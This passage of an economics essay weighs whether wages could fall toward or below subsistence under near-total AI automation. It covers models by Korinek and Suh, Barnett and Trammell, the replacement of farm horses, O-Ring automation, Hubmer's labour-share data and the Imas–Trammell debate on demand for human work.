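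Korinek and Suh describe another way this could happen. In an extension of their model, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines can do every task a worker can, her wage drops to what a machine earns, while workers who can do more complex tasks than machines can earn more and more. If a few people always stay ahead of the machines, a shrinking group of superstars becomes ever richer and nearly everyone else earns a machine's wage. The average wage could rise throughout.

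### What economists forecast

Few economists expect anything like this soon. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. These respondents also expected American output to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical official and private forecasts, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, in line with an ageing population. Economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid progress at 14 per cent.

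Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. In his interview with Patel, Imas cited a 2026 post by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh as showing that economists' labour-market forecasts point in every direction. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* draws on the same survey, in which AI experts tended to forecast faster growth than economists. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh think the spread partly reflects real differences of opinion. They also blame weak incentives, since the survey paid economists to take part but did not penalise them for being wrong, and few have done the detailed work of predicting which occupations will shrink and when.

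They propose that AI companies and philanthropists pay for prediction markets, in which traders bet their own money on official figures such as employment and wages in a given occupation. Imas agrees that such markets would be more useful than individual forecasts. The contracts would run for one, two or five years, and could help a student choose a career or a government plan retraining. But in most of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages are still rising, or have only just begun to fall, for at least the first few years.

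## Whether a comparative-advantage wage would be enough to live on

Comparative advantage can leave a worker with a job but very little pay, like the letter-writer whose wage fell from 20 to 0.4. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can collapse to what a machine earns. That could be plenty or too little to live on, depending on the price of food and housing. Smith and his critics mostly agree about whether people would have work, but disagree about what those prices would be.

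### Smith's condition

Smith's optimism depends on AI being limited by something people don't need, such as compute. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. In Noahpinion, he accepts that if firms could make more compute just by using more energy, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. He mentions milder cases from the past. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

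He doubts that energy is the real limit on compute. He cites Rock's Law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Because energy prices have changed little over time, he argues, the rising cost must come from bottlenecks in chip-making, which bidding electricity away from households would not remove. Rock's Law is weak support for this, because it describes the cost of one factory and not the cost of computing, which has been falling.

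### An acre of machines or an acre of wheat

In a simple example, an acre of land can either grow food for five people or hold machines, and one person does as much work as one machine. Machines and farms need nothing except land. Landowners rent each acre to whoever pays most, so farmers have to match what machine owners offer. At first an acre holds one machine. Later, engineers fit 50 onto it, and new methods double the output of each machine and each person.

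| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on an acre | 1 | 50 |
| Goods made in a year by one machine or one person | 20 | 40 |
| Yearly rent of an acre, in goods | 20 | 2,000 |
| Price of a year's food for one person, in goods | 4 | 400 |
| Yearly wage, in goods | 20 | 40 |
| Yearly wage, in years of food | 5 | 0.1 |

The worker's wage buys twice as many machine-made goods as before, but it used to feed five people and now feeds her for about five weeks. A comparative advantage helps only a little. If it took three machines to match her at her best task, she would earn 120 units of goods, enough to feed her for less than four months.

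Suppose a machine can do the same work as a worker. Her yearly wage, measured in years of food, is the number of people an acre can feed divided by the number of these machines it can hold. She can live on that wage only if feeding her takes no more land than the machine needs.

The squeeze also happens only if machine owners want the land that farmers use and somebody wants the additional goods. If the rich have all they want of what machines make, rents stop rising. Owners might also put machines in deserts, where they would take little land from farms.

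### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, made the general case. He writes output as

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

L is labour, including AI systems that do people's work. K is other capital, such as factories and roads, W is land and anything else that nobody can make more of, and A is technology. If L and K both double while W and A stay the same, an additional worker adds less to output than before, and the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c). If c is 0.1, the wage falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling and halves after ten. To keep the wage constant, technology has to improve by about 7 per cent with each doubling.

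Barnett expects infrastructure to run short before land does. The world's compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take far longer because of planning and permits. A rapid increase in AI workers could therefore crowd the existing factories and roads and push wages down. However, AI would also help to build infrastructure and improve technology, and he thinks wages could well rise for many years. In the long run he expects invention to slow, because even 1 per cent annual productivity growth would multiply output about 10^129 times in 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each additional machine leaves less land and energy for everyone else.

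Wages stayed near subsistence for most of history because population grew faster than farming improved. They could not stay below it for long, because people starved and the survivors could then charge more. Machines remove this floor because their number does not shrink when wages fall below the cost of feeding a person. Wages can then keep falling until they reach the cost of running a machine, which Barnett thinks could be much lower than subsistence because machines don't tire or lose concentration.

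He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses rather than results from the formula, and they allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds similar conditions for falling wages but makes the danger sound more remote. If machines simply become more plentiful and productive, he finds that wages reliably fall only when machines are close substitutes for people and some scarce resource makes each additional machine less useful. Owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so he thinks this pressure is weak for now. That is reassuring for the next few doublings but not for a thousandfold expansion, because if nothing replaces land and energy well, their share of income will rise as they become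 scarce.

Trammell also shows that wages can fall without any shortage of land. In one of his examples,

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α·(BL)^(1−α).

Some capital serves as tools for people, and the rest works without them. A measures how productive capital is without people, and B measures how productive people are with their tools. When A rises, investors move capital out of people's tools and into machines that work alone. If α, capital's share of the income from work done with tools, is a third, the wage is proportional to B divided by the square root of A. A hundredfold rise in A therefore cuts the wage by 90 per cent if B stays the same, and B must rise tenfold to keep the wage from falling. Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall does not cover this case, because workers in his starting economy had no machines to lose.

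Theory does not determine where wages would settle, either. Trammell argues that the level Korinek and Suh calculate depends on an arbitrary choice about what stays the same when machines become perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell says Korinek agreed that the choice had no particular justification.

### Newman's objection

In March 2024 the blogger Steve Newman raised the problem with Smith by email, and he later published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asks what a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would do. He thinks the overlord would stop supporting people and put everything into "fabs fabs fabs" (chip factories) and the solar panels and mining robots needed to supply them. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. Compute is scarce at any given moment, but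 the overlord could always make more of it with the resources that provide people's food and housing.

No market has an overlord, but rents and energy prices could have the same effect as one if machine owners outbid everyone else. Smith replied that comparative advantage depends on a limit to how much compute firms can build, and that he did not know whether such a limit would last. Newman pointed out that, despite Rock's Law, companies could keep building factories, of an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed.

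They ended up agreeing on four points:

1. If something naturally limits how many AI systems firms can build and run, there should be plenty of work for people.
2. A legal limit, such as a cap on the electricity that data centres use, would have the same effect.
3. A government could instead share out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources. People might not find conventional jobs, but they would not need them.
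4. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become very poor.

Smith added that the last point applies only if AI can replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect any serious natural limit, so he thinks people's welfare would depend on politics.

### What happened to the horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had on farms.

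Horses had stayed in work as many earlier machines arrived. According to Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways ruined long-distance coach services but created more work for horses carrying goods and passengers to and from the stations. Until about 1915, the lump-of-labour assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do would have led to wrong predictions about horses.

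The petrol engine then replaced horses in nearly all their work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960. The change took decades because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of crops. A tractor that could do both appeared in 1924, but nearly a fifth of farms still kept tractors and draught animals in 1940.

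Horses never lost their comparative advantage. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul a load of five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse should plough. If it ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul another ten ton-miles. But if that haulage earns 50 cents and the horse's keep costs 60, the farmer is better off without the horse.

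Horses were still replaced even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the discussion below the essay, its writer suggests that the main reason was the cost of stabling, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors did not lower, and concedes that this weakens the comparison, because AI might lower almost all the costs of keeping a person. Smith thinks horses lost out to better uses of city land and of people's time. Land use also shifted in the opposite direction from Barnett's scenario. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, and the rest became available to feed people.

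Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people differ from horses in three ways:

- **Substitution.** Engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything, whereas AI's advantage over people varies from task to task. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for one another.
- **Tools.** New technology makes people more productive, but a horse can't drive a tractor.
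- **Ownership.** People own the machines and can spend the proceeds on what other people make.

He also points out that over the past few centuries the number of people competing for work grew enormously while wages rose.

The substitution argument is weaker than it looks. Tabarrok notes that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls faster. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of his essay, *What about the horses*, asks what happens if a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive and a better AI system needs ten. It doesn't help people that AI's advantage over them varies between tasks if the advantage is large in all of them. Tabarrok's point about tools is stronger, but it depends on inventors continuing to improve what people use, just as Trammell's B has to rise along with A. Tabarrok worries most about fairly expensive robots with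 roughly human intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

Albrecht argues that workers would share the fate of horses only if none of the money people spend reached workers anywhere in the supply chain. If machines did all the work behind 85 per cent of spending, and workers received 30 per cent of the rest, the labour share would be 4.5 per cent. He offers this figure as a floor, not a forecast. At that share, output per worker would have to be about 13 times as high as today for the average wage to match today's, and rents could still absorb much of that wage.

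### When hiring a person lowers output

Comparative-advantage calculations assume that a worse worker is only slower, so their work still adds something. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) instead models production in which a mistake at one step can ruin the whole product.

Say a product takes ten steps and machines get each step right 99 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the products work. If a person who is right 90 per cent of the time takes over one step, only 82 per cent do. Her extra errors cost the firm about £82 per product made if a working product is worth £1,000, and about £8,200 if it is worth £100,000. A firm will employ her only if the machine time she frees is worth more than that, so she can be too expensive even if she works for nothing.

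In Kremer's model, careful workers team up with other careful workers, and less careful workers still work, but with one another and for much lower pay. If the same happened with AI, people might still make things together, but they would have to earn enough from those products to pay for the land and energy they need.

Combining a person with AI can also lower the quality of decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a person who weighed the AI's advice perfectly would always improve the decision. But people who overlook how much of their information the AI already has count the same evidence twice, and once the AI is capable enough, it does better without them. So knowing something useful may not be enough to keep a person in a paid job supervising AI.

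### Why a worker can become valuable and then unnecessary

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to the tasks within one job. Output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and a worker does each task better if she spends more time on it. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others.

In a simple version, a job has five tasks and the worker has ten hours. Quality equals the hours she spends on a task, so with two hours on each, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Machines cost nothing and perform any task at a fixed quality. The firm gives her whichever tasks make output highest:

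| Quality of machines | Tasks the worker does | Output with her | Output without her | Most the firm would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 39 | 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 32 | 168 |
| 5 | 1 | 6,250 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| 8 | 1 | 40,960 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| 9 | 1 | 65,610 | 59,049 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Her value to the firm rises more than two-hundredfold as machines improve, because the quality of work on her task multiplies the quality of the machines' work on the others. This multiplication also means the firm loses more by giving a task to someone who does it worse than a machine. At quality 11, employing her would reduce output by about 15,000. If compute were expensive, the firm might still keep her on to save machine time.

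Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. Gans starts from this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to work on a client's strategy. The table supports Amodei's claim as long as the lawyer is better than the machine at strategy.

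Firms also have reasons to automate the last tasks suddenly. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that spending $10 million to automate a job's only remaining task saves the worker's whole salary, unlike spending it on one of twenty tasks. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants. A reader replied that firms might ignore consultants' jobs until only one task remained and then suddenly replace them. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, finds a similar pattern in theory. Automating the first tasks in a closely related group changes output little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks changes output much more.

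A person may even lose a task at which she has the comparative advantage. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. Suppose AI does the first and third steps for £1 each, and the middle step costs £6 if AI does it or £4 if a person does. If passing the work to the person and checking it afterwards costs £3, the total is £9 with her and £8 if AI does all three steps. Consistent with this model, they find that firms are more likely to use AI for a step when they use it for the neighbouring steps, but neighbouring steps are often similar kinds of work, which could produce the same pattern.

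### Cheaper food, reserved land and income from property

AI might make food and energy cheap enough for people to live on low wages. In the discussion of *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reader describes the outcome as a race between falling wages and falling prices. In the acre example, a tenfold rise in crop yields would let the worker's 40 units of goods buy exactly one year's food, leaving nothing for housing. If engineers then fitted more machines on each acre, she would again be unable to afford enough food. Cheaper farming lowers food prices only if rents don't rise enough to cancel the saving.

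Governments could reserve land and energy for people. If the country in the example had 100 acres and 100 people, a law setting aside 20 acres for farming would feed everybody. The country would give up a fifth of the goods its land could produce, and that share would not grow however good the machines became. If only one country capped data centres' electricity, companies might build them abroad, but the country's own land and electricity would still be left for its people.

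People can also live on income other than wages. Anyone who owned a fifth of an acre in the example could always buy enough food with the rent, because the rent and the price of food rise together. Barnett expects most people to live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity even if wages collapse. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the same case in *Life after work*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, which has an interest in the argument because it aims to automate work.

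Many people own almost nothing, so this reply depends on redistribution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, emphasise that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. They cite the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one. Trammell thinks full automation could make redistribution easier, since governments now hold back partly because high taxes discourage productive people from working, and taxes would not discourage robots. But ownership protects people's living standards only if they can keep what they own. Barnett warns that people could lose their property through expropriation or revolution, and Smith warns that AI systems might one day own themselves and keep the profits.

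### Chips, electricity and memory in 2026

In 2026 machines have begun to compete with people for some inputs, but there is no sign yet that this has made food scarcer. The rise in chip rents described earlier fits Smith's argument.

The evidence on electricity is less reassuring. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). The agency also says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. A shortage of chip packaging is the kind of limit Smith has in mind, but households and other businesses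 also need grids and power equipment.

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI outbidding ordinary buyers. According to figures from the market researcher IDC in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The poorest buyers lose most, as they would if the scarce input were land. But this shortage may pass, because companies can build more memory factories but can add very little land.

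Better data on costs could test Smith's condition directly. If chips and the factories that make them account for most of the cost of running AI, diverting electricity and land from people will not add much computing power. If energy and land come to account for most of it, computing power will be limited by resources that people also need. The share of national income that goes to owners of land, energy and minerals would show whether the squeeze Barnett predicts has begun, since Trammell doubts that prediction because the share is small.

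Researchers would have to compare pay with the prices of food, rent and electricity separately, because falling prices for machine-made goods could offset rising rents in an average price index. The most informative workers to follow would be those whose tasks AI can already do in full, especially near large data centres. If their pay keeps buying as much housing and power as before while the number of chips multiplies, Smith's optimism will look better founded.

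## Whether richer people spend on human work or on new machine-made goods

What people can earn after near-total automation depends on what their customers buy as they get richer. Imas and Trammell both accept that people could have enough of the machine-made goods that exist today, but they disagree about how people would spend the money they save. Imas expects much of it to be spent on work that people do for one another, while Trammell expects machines to keep supplying new things to buy. Imas's evidence comes mainly from comparing rich and poor households, and Trammell's from comparing the past with the present.

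### What rich households buy

Imas uses the 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, a US government survey of what households buy. The richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. He writes that the ratios are much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education, where the human element matters more.

The restaurant figures give him only weak support. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Deciles of income before taxes*, which uses data from the same survey, the richest tenth spent 5.4 times as much as the poorest tenth in total and 5.9 times as much on eating out. Eating out took 5.1 per cent of the richest tenth's budget and 4.7 per cent of the poorest tenth's. The clear difference was in groceries, which took 5.5 per cent of the richest tenth's budget and 12.5 per cent of the poorest tenth's.

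Education fits his claim better. Households in the richest fifth spent $3,678 on it in 2022, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The average household spent $1,335, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025). Education took up about 2.6 per cent of the richest fifth's budget and 1.8 per cent of the average household's.

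Budgets also leave out most of what people save. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the richest fifth had 16 times the pre-tax income of the poorest fifth but spent only 4.2 times as much. Part of the gap comes from taxes and saving, and part from the poorest fifth spending twice its income. Savings may never pay for human work, so income is the better measure. In 2022 eating out took about 3.7 per cent of the richest fifth's income after tax, but 4.8 per cent for the middle two tenths. A service can therefore take a growing share of people's spending while its share of their income shrinks.

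### How much labour a household's shopping pays for

A more thorough comparison covers everything that households buy. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, calculated how much of each household's spending ends up as wages. He counted wages along the whole supply chain, using

labour share of a good = β × (labour share in the final industry) + (1−β) × (average labour share of its inputs),

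where β is the part of the price that the final industry adds. Suppose a £10 meal contains £4 of ingredients, and half of what the ingredients cost goes to workers. If the restaurant pays £4 of the other £6 in wages, workers receive £6 in all, and the meal's labour share is 60 per cent.

Richer households buy goods with higher labour shares. In a 2018 version of Hubmer's paper, the labour share of purchases is six to eight percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. The pattern appears in every decade from the 1980s. Some of the difference may reflect the tastes of educated people rather than the effect of money. When Hubmer controlled for education and occupation, the link between income and labour-intensive spending weakened by about a fifth.

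The supplement to the published paper gives averages by sector for 1982 to 2012. These are some of them:

| What households buy | Income elasticity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97 | 66% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.68 | 71% |
| Education | 1.43 | 79% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.35 | 75% |
| Cars, electronics and similar manufactures | 1.17 | 66% |
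| Utilities | 0.70 | 43% |
| Housing | 0.46 | 17% |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 0.44 | 56% |

The arts have the highest income elasticity of any sector in Hubmer's data, and education, health care and restaurants have elasticities well above one. This is good evidence for Imas's claim that as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their budgets on the kinds of services he has in mind.

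It is weaker evidence that richer people are paying to have a person do the work. Cars and electronics have the same labour share as the arts, but few drivers care whether a person welded the door. Hubmer measures the labour that production needs today, whether or not buyers want a person to do it. Near-total automation could remove almost all the labour from making a car but leave much of it in a concert. The table doesn't show how much labour would remain in health care, where patients may want a human nurse but not a human billing clerk.

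Housing contributes to the pattern because poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on it, and most of that money goes to property owners. But the pattern survived when Hubmer left out each broad sector in turn, so it doesn't depend on housing. It nearly disappears if he sorts everything into just services and manufactures, because their average labour shares are so similar. So the long shift of spending towards services, which Comin and colleagues trace mainly to rising incomes, did not necessarily raise labour's share by itself.

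### Why the labour share fell anyway

If people spend more on labour-intensive goods as they get richer, economic growth should raise labour's share of income. Hubmer finds that it did push the share up, but that cheaper machines pushed it down harder. In the 2018 version he used a model to separate the effects, in percentage points:

| Effect on the labour share | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
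| People got richer and bought more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Firms replaced labour with machines | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switched to goods that machines had made cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 |

Until the early 1980s the first two effects roughly cancelled out. Then the price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods began to fall by about 6 per cent a year instead of 3, and the second effect outweighed the first. The published supplement reports a similar split without using the model. Between 1982 and 2012, shifts in what people bought added 3.0 points to the labour share of consumption, while falling labour shares within individual goods subtracted 8.5.

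Hubmer's explanation depends on his estimate that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is about 1.4. Most studies put it below one, in which case cheaper machines would raise labour's share. He argues that other estimates miss substitution along the supply chain, such as when a firm buys in parts that need less labour. He also assumes that equipment prices fell because of technical progress unrelated to the firms' own circumstances. If equipment improved fastest in the industries that use it most, his estimate is too high, but his simulations suggest that a realistic correction lowers it only from 1.39 to 1.32.

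Imas has questioned whether the labour share fell at all, but *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) finds that the American labour share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression.

### An economist in Mongolia

Drawing on Hubmer, Trammell notes in the Forethought essay that labour's share fell in the US even though Americans' taste for labour-intensive goods grew with income and machines kept getting cheaper, both of which might have protected it. He attributes the fall to technology, which kept creating new uses for capital. Hubmer's study tracks 362 fixed categories of goods, but Trammell points out that the products within each category change, and that new ones have needed less labour on average.

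Trammell illustrates the argument with an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. Most people there produce horses, cheese and yurts, and very few sing for a living. The economist reasons that people will get better at producing horses and cheese until everyone has enough, while a song will always take the same amount of singing, so singers will end up with all the income. A thousand years later, singers' share of income is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to the invention of things that no number of horses could replace, such as cars and smartphones.

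The economist's mistake was to assume a fixed list of goods. Trammell corrects it by changing his formula for wellbeing to

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K and L are again machine-made goods and human services per person, and N is the most wellbeing that machine-made goods could provide. N rises whenever somebody invents something people want. The same reasoning as before gives

labour share = L·e^(−L) ÷ (L·e^(−L) + K·e^(−K/N)).

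Suppose L stays at 1, K and N also start at 1, and machines then make a hundred times as much:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Most wellbeing they could provide (N) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 18 | 49% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

Invention can grow more slowly than production and still hold down labour's share, since an 18-fold rise in N is enough to offset a hundredfold rise in K. But the result is very sensitive to N, because labour receives nearly everything if N rises tenfold and almost nothing if N rises fiftyfold. Nobody has measured N, so the formula shows what Imas and Trammell disagree about but can't settle it.

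Trammell thinks AI will raise N quickly, because machines will also do the inventing. In that case, much of the income may go to research rather than to the goods. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, and people would rather have something new than more of the same, it makes sense to put an ever larger share of machines into research. He observes that research's share of income, unlike live music's, has grown over time.

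As some goods become plentiful, people find enough new uses for them that their share of the economy rises, but this doesn't always happen. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel. As production grew a thousandfold, people put it into cars and jet engines and made plastics from it, and its share of the economy rose. Water's share is lower where water is plentiful, and computing's share has fallen since the dot-com boom. Trammell bets that the share of capital as a whole will rise as oil's did, because intelligent machines would be more versatile than any earlier product.

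The Mongolian economist would have been wrong about singers, but workers as a whole benefited from new goods such as cars and smartphones, because until now people have had to make them. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, even use the shift in demand towards more sophisticated goods to explain why labour kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. The Mongolian example matters far more once machines can make new goods without people.

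### Coca-Cola and its rivals

Human work might keep its value if nothing else is quite like it. Trammell replies that the same is true of most branded products, and that it has rarely been enough to preserve their share of sales. Coca-Cola Original fell from over 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent today.

He argues that Coca-Cola was better placed than workers will be. The company can limit supply to keep its profits up, which workers could do only if everyone in every industry joined one union. If 7Up had been the only other soda and its makers had kept producing more, its price would have collapsed and Coke's share would have grown. Instead, rival firms invented other drinks and made each in the most profitable quantity, so customers never had so much of any one drink that they would pay a great deal for a Coke.

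Total pay could grow even if human work's share of spending falls, as may have happened with sales of Coke. If Americans now spend five times as much on soda and Coke's share has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, spending on Coke has doubled.

The comparison also assumes that customers are no more attached to people than to a brand. Trammell admits that labour has been the main exception to his rule, since nobody has found a good substitute for a nurse, a teacher or a hairdresser. He thinks this is because human minds and hands have been far more capable than anything else available, an advantage that near-total automation would remove. He also accepts that even an enormous effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

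### Artisans and servants

Factories ruined many weavers, tailors and furniture makers, but Imas doesn't think this shows that customers cared little about who made their goods. A machine-made shirt or chair did the same job at a tiny fraction of the price, and most households were too poor to pay for more. Once such goods are cheap and incomes are high enough, he expects spending to move back to things that people make, so he regards the decline of artisans as one stage in a longer process.

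Domestic service is a harder case for him. At the start of the twentieth century it was one of the largest employers of women in Britain and the United States, but it shrank greatly as both countries grew richer. The households that gave up their servants were not poor, and many bought washing machines and vacuum cleaners instead, which suggests they had mostly wanted clean clothes and floors.

However, servants also became scarce, because women could earn more in offices, shops and factories. This raised servants' wages, and some of their work moved to paid staff in restaurants, nurseries and care homes. Near-total automation could reverse that rise in wages. If machines took over office and factory jobs, domestic workers would have fewer alternatives, and rich households could afford to hire more of them. Spending on servants might then recover because people had nowhere better to work,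 as Meade feared.

### Can today's rich stand in for a richer future?

Imas argues that if everyone becomes as rich as today's billionaires, everyone will want the things billionaires buy now. Billionaires wear handmade clothes, collect art by particular artists and eat food picked and cooked by hand.

In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are far richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on human performers. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026, because the American can buy things that did not exist then. Comparisons between rich and poor households miss this effect because they hold the list of available goods fixed, while economic growth adds new ones.

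Imas answered that medieval lords never had to choose between a craftsman's work and a cheap machine-made copy. Rich people today can buy almost anything a machine can make, yet still spend heavily on human work. He also repeated that performers were the wrong group to count, because most of the jobs he has in mind are in fields such as care, teaching and hospitality.

Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal and could keep rising. But he did not accept the point about billionaires. He said they buy human work because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would prefer, and that a future middle class might spend less on human work than billionaires do now. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions, since both are asking whether new machine-made goods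 will outweigh the shift towards human services.

Trammell's argument about method is stronger. Today's rich live among machines, as Imas says, but those machines can't do everything a person can. When rich people hire a tutor or a private chef, they may want a human to do the work, or they may just want the best teaching and food available. Imas is more convincing about what to count, because a proxy as small as the performing arts would miss most of the jobs at stake.

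### What would decide it

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data on elasticities of consumer demand needed to answer this question. He has proposed a survey of what customers would pay to keep a person involved, which would distinguish wanting a person from needing one. To be relevant to the argument with Trammell, it would have to cover people with very different incomes. Suppose a household with £50,000 a year pays £1,000 extra to have people do things that machines could do. If a household with £500,000 pays £20,000 extra, the income elasticity is about 1.3 and the share of income spent this way rises from 2% to 4%. If it pays £5,000, the elasticity is about 0.7 and the share falls to 1%.

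Patel pointed out that no survey can cover goods that don't exist yet, such as a drug made entirely by AI that keeps improving people's health. Imas agreed, and accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods arrived fast enough and human services did not also become more varied.

Researchers could partly solve this problem by repeating the survey every few years and comparing households with the same real income at different dates. Hubmer made a similar comparison for labour of all kinds and found that households with a given real income bought goods that were less labour-intensive in the 2010s than in the 1980s, mainly because production needed less labour. Trammell would probably be right if spending on work that buyers specifically want from a person also fell at a given income as new products appeared, while Imas would have the better case if it held steady or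 rose.

Researchers could test this more directly by checking whether households that start paying for an AI tutor or a driverless taxi cut back on human teachers and drivers or on other things that machines provide. Imas regards the demand for computing as the biggest unknown. If people keep finding valuable new uses for it, computing could take a growing share of income even as each calculation gets cheaper, leaving less to spend on human work.

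## How much more people pay for a human when a machine can do the job

Nobody has yet run the survey that Imas proposed, so the direct evidence on how much more people would pay for a human comes from smaller experiments and a few markets. Experimenters have offered people human and machine versions of pictures, stories, songs, sympathy and job interviews. The results seem to contradict one another, partly because people have several reasons for preferring a human and most experiments don't separate them.

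### Three reasons for preferring a person

A customer may pay more for a human because she believes people do the job better. She may dislike AI, perhaps because she finds it unsettling or resents what it does to artists. Or she may simply want a person, even if she knew the machine did the job better.

Once machines are better at everything, the only preference for human workers that is sure to matter is wanting a person regardless of who does the job better. A parent who hires a human tutor because she thinks people teach better will switch once machines clearly teach better. A dislike of AI may fade as people get used to it. Even if it lasts, it gives sellers a reason to hide their use of AI, since that costs less than hiring a person.

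Experimenters can partly separate these reasons by changing the label on the same piece of work. If a reader offers £10 for an unlabelled poem, £8 when it is labelled as written by AI and £10 when it is labelled as written by a person, she dislikes AI work. If she instead offers £10 with the AI label and £12 with the human one, she favours human work, though perhaps only because she assumes that people write better. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people valued content more when they knew a person had made it, but did not value it less when they knew AI had. To rule out the assumption about quality, experimenters have to find people who think the machine did better and choose the person anyway.

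### Pictures, stories and songs

In the art-print experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, participants bid real money for physical prints. The experimenters varied how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. If both were worth £100 in a large edition, the single human print would fetch £144 and the single AI print £121, so the human print would sell for 19 per cent more.

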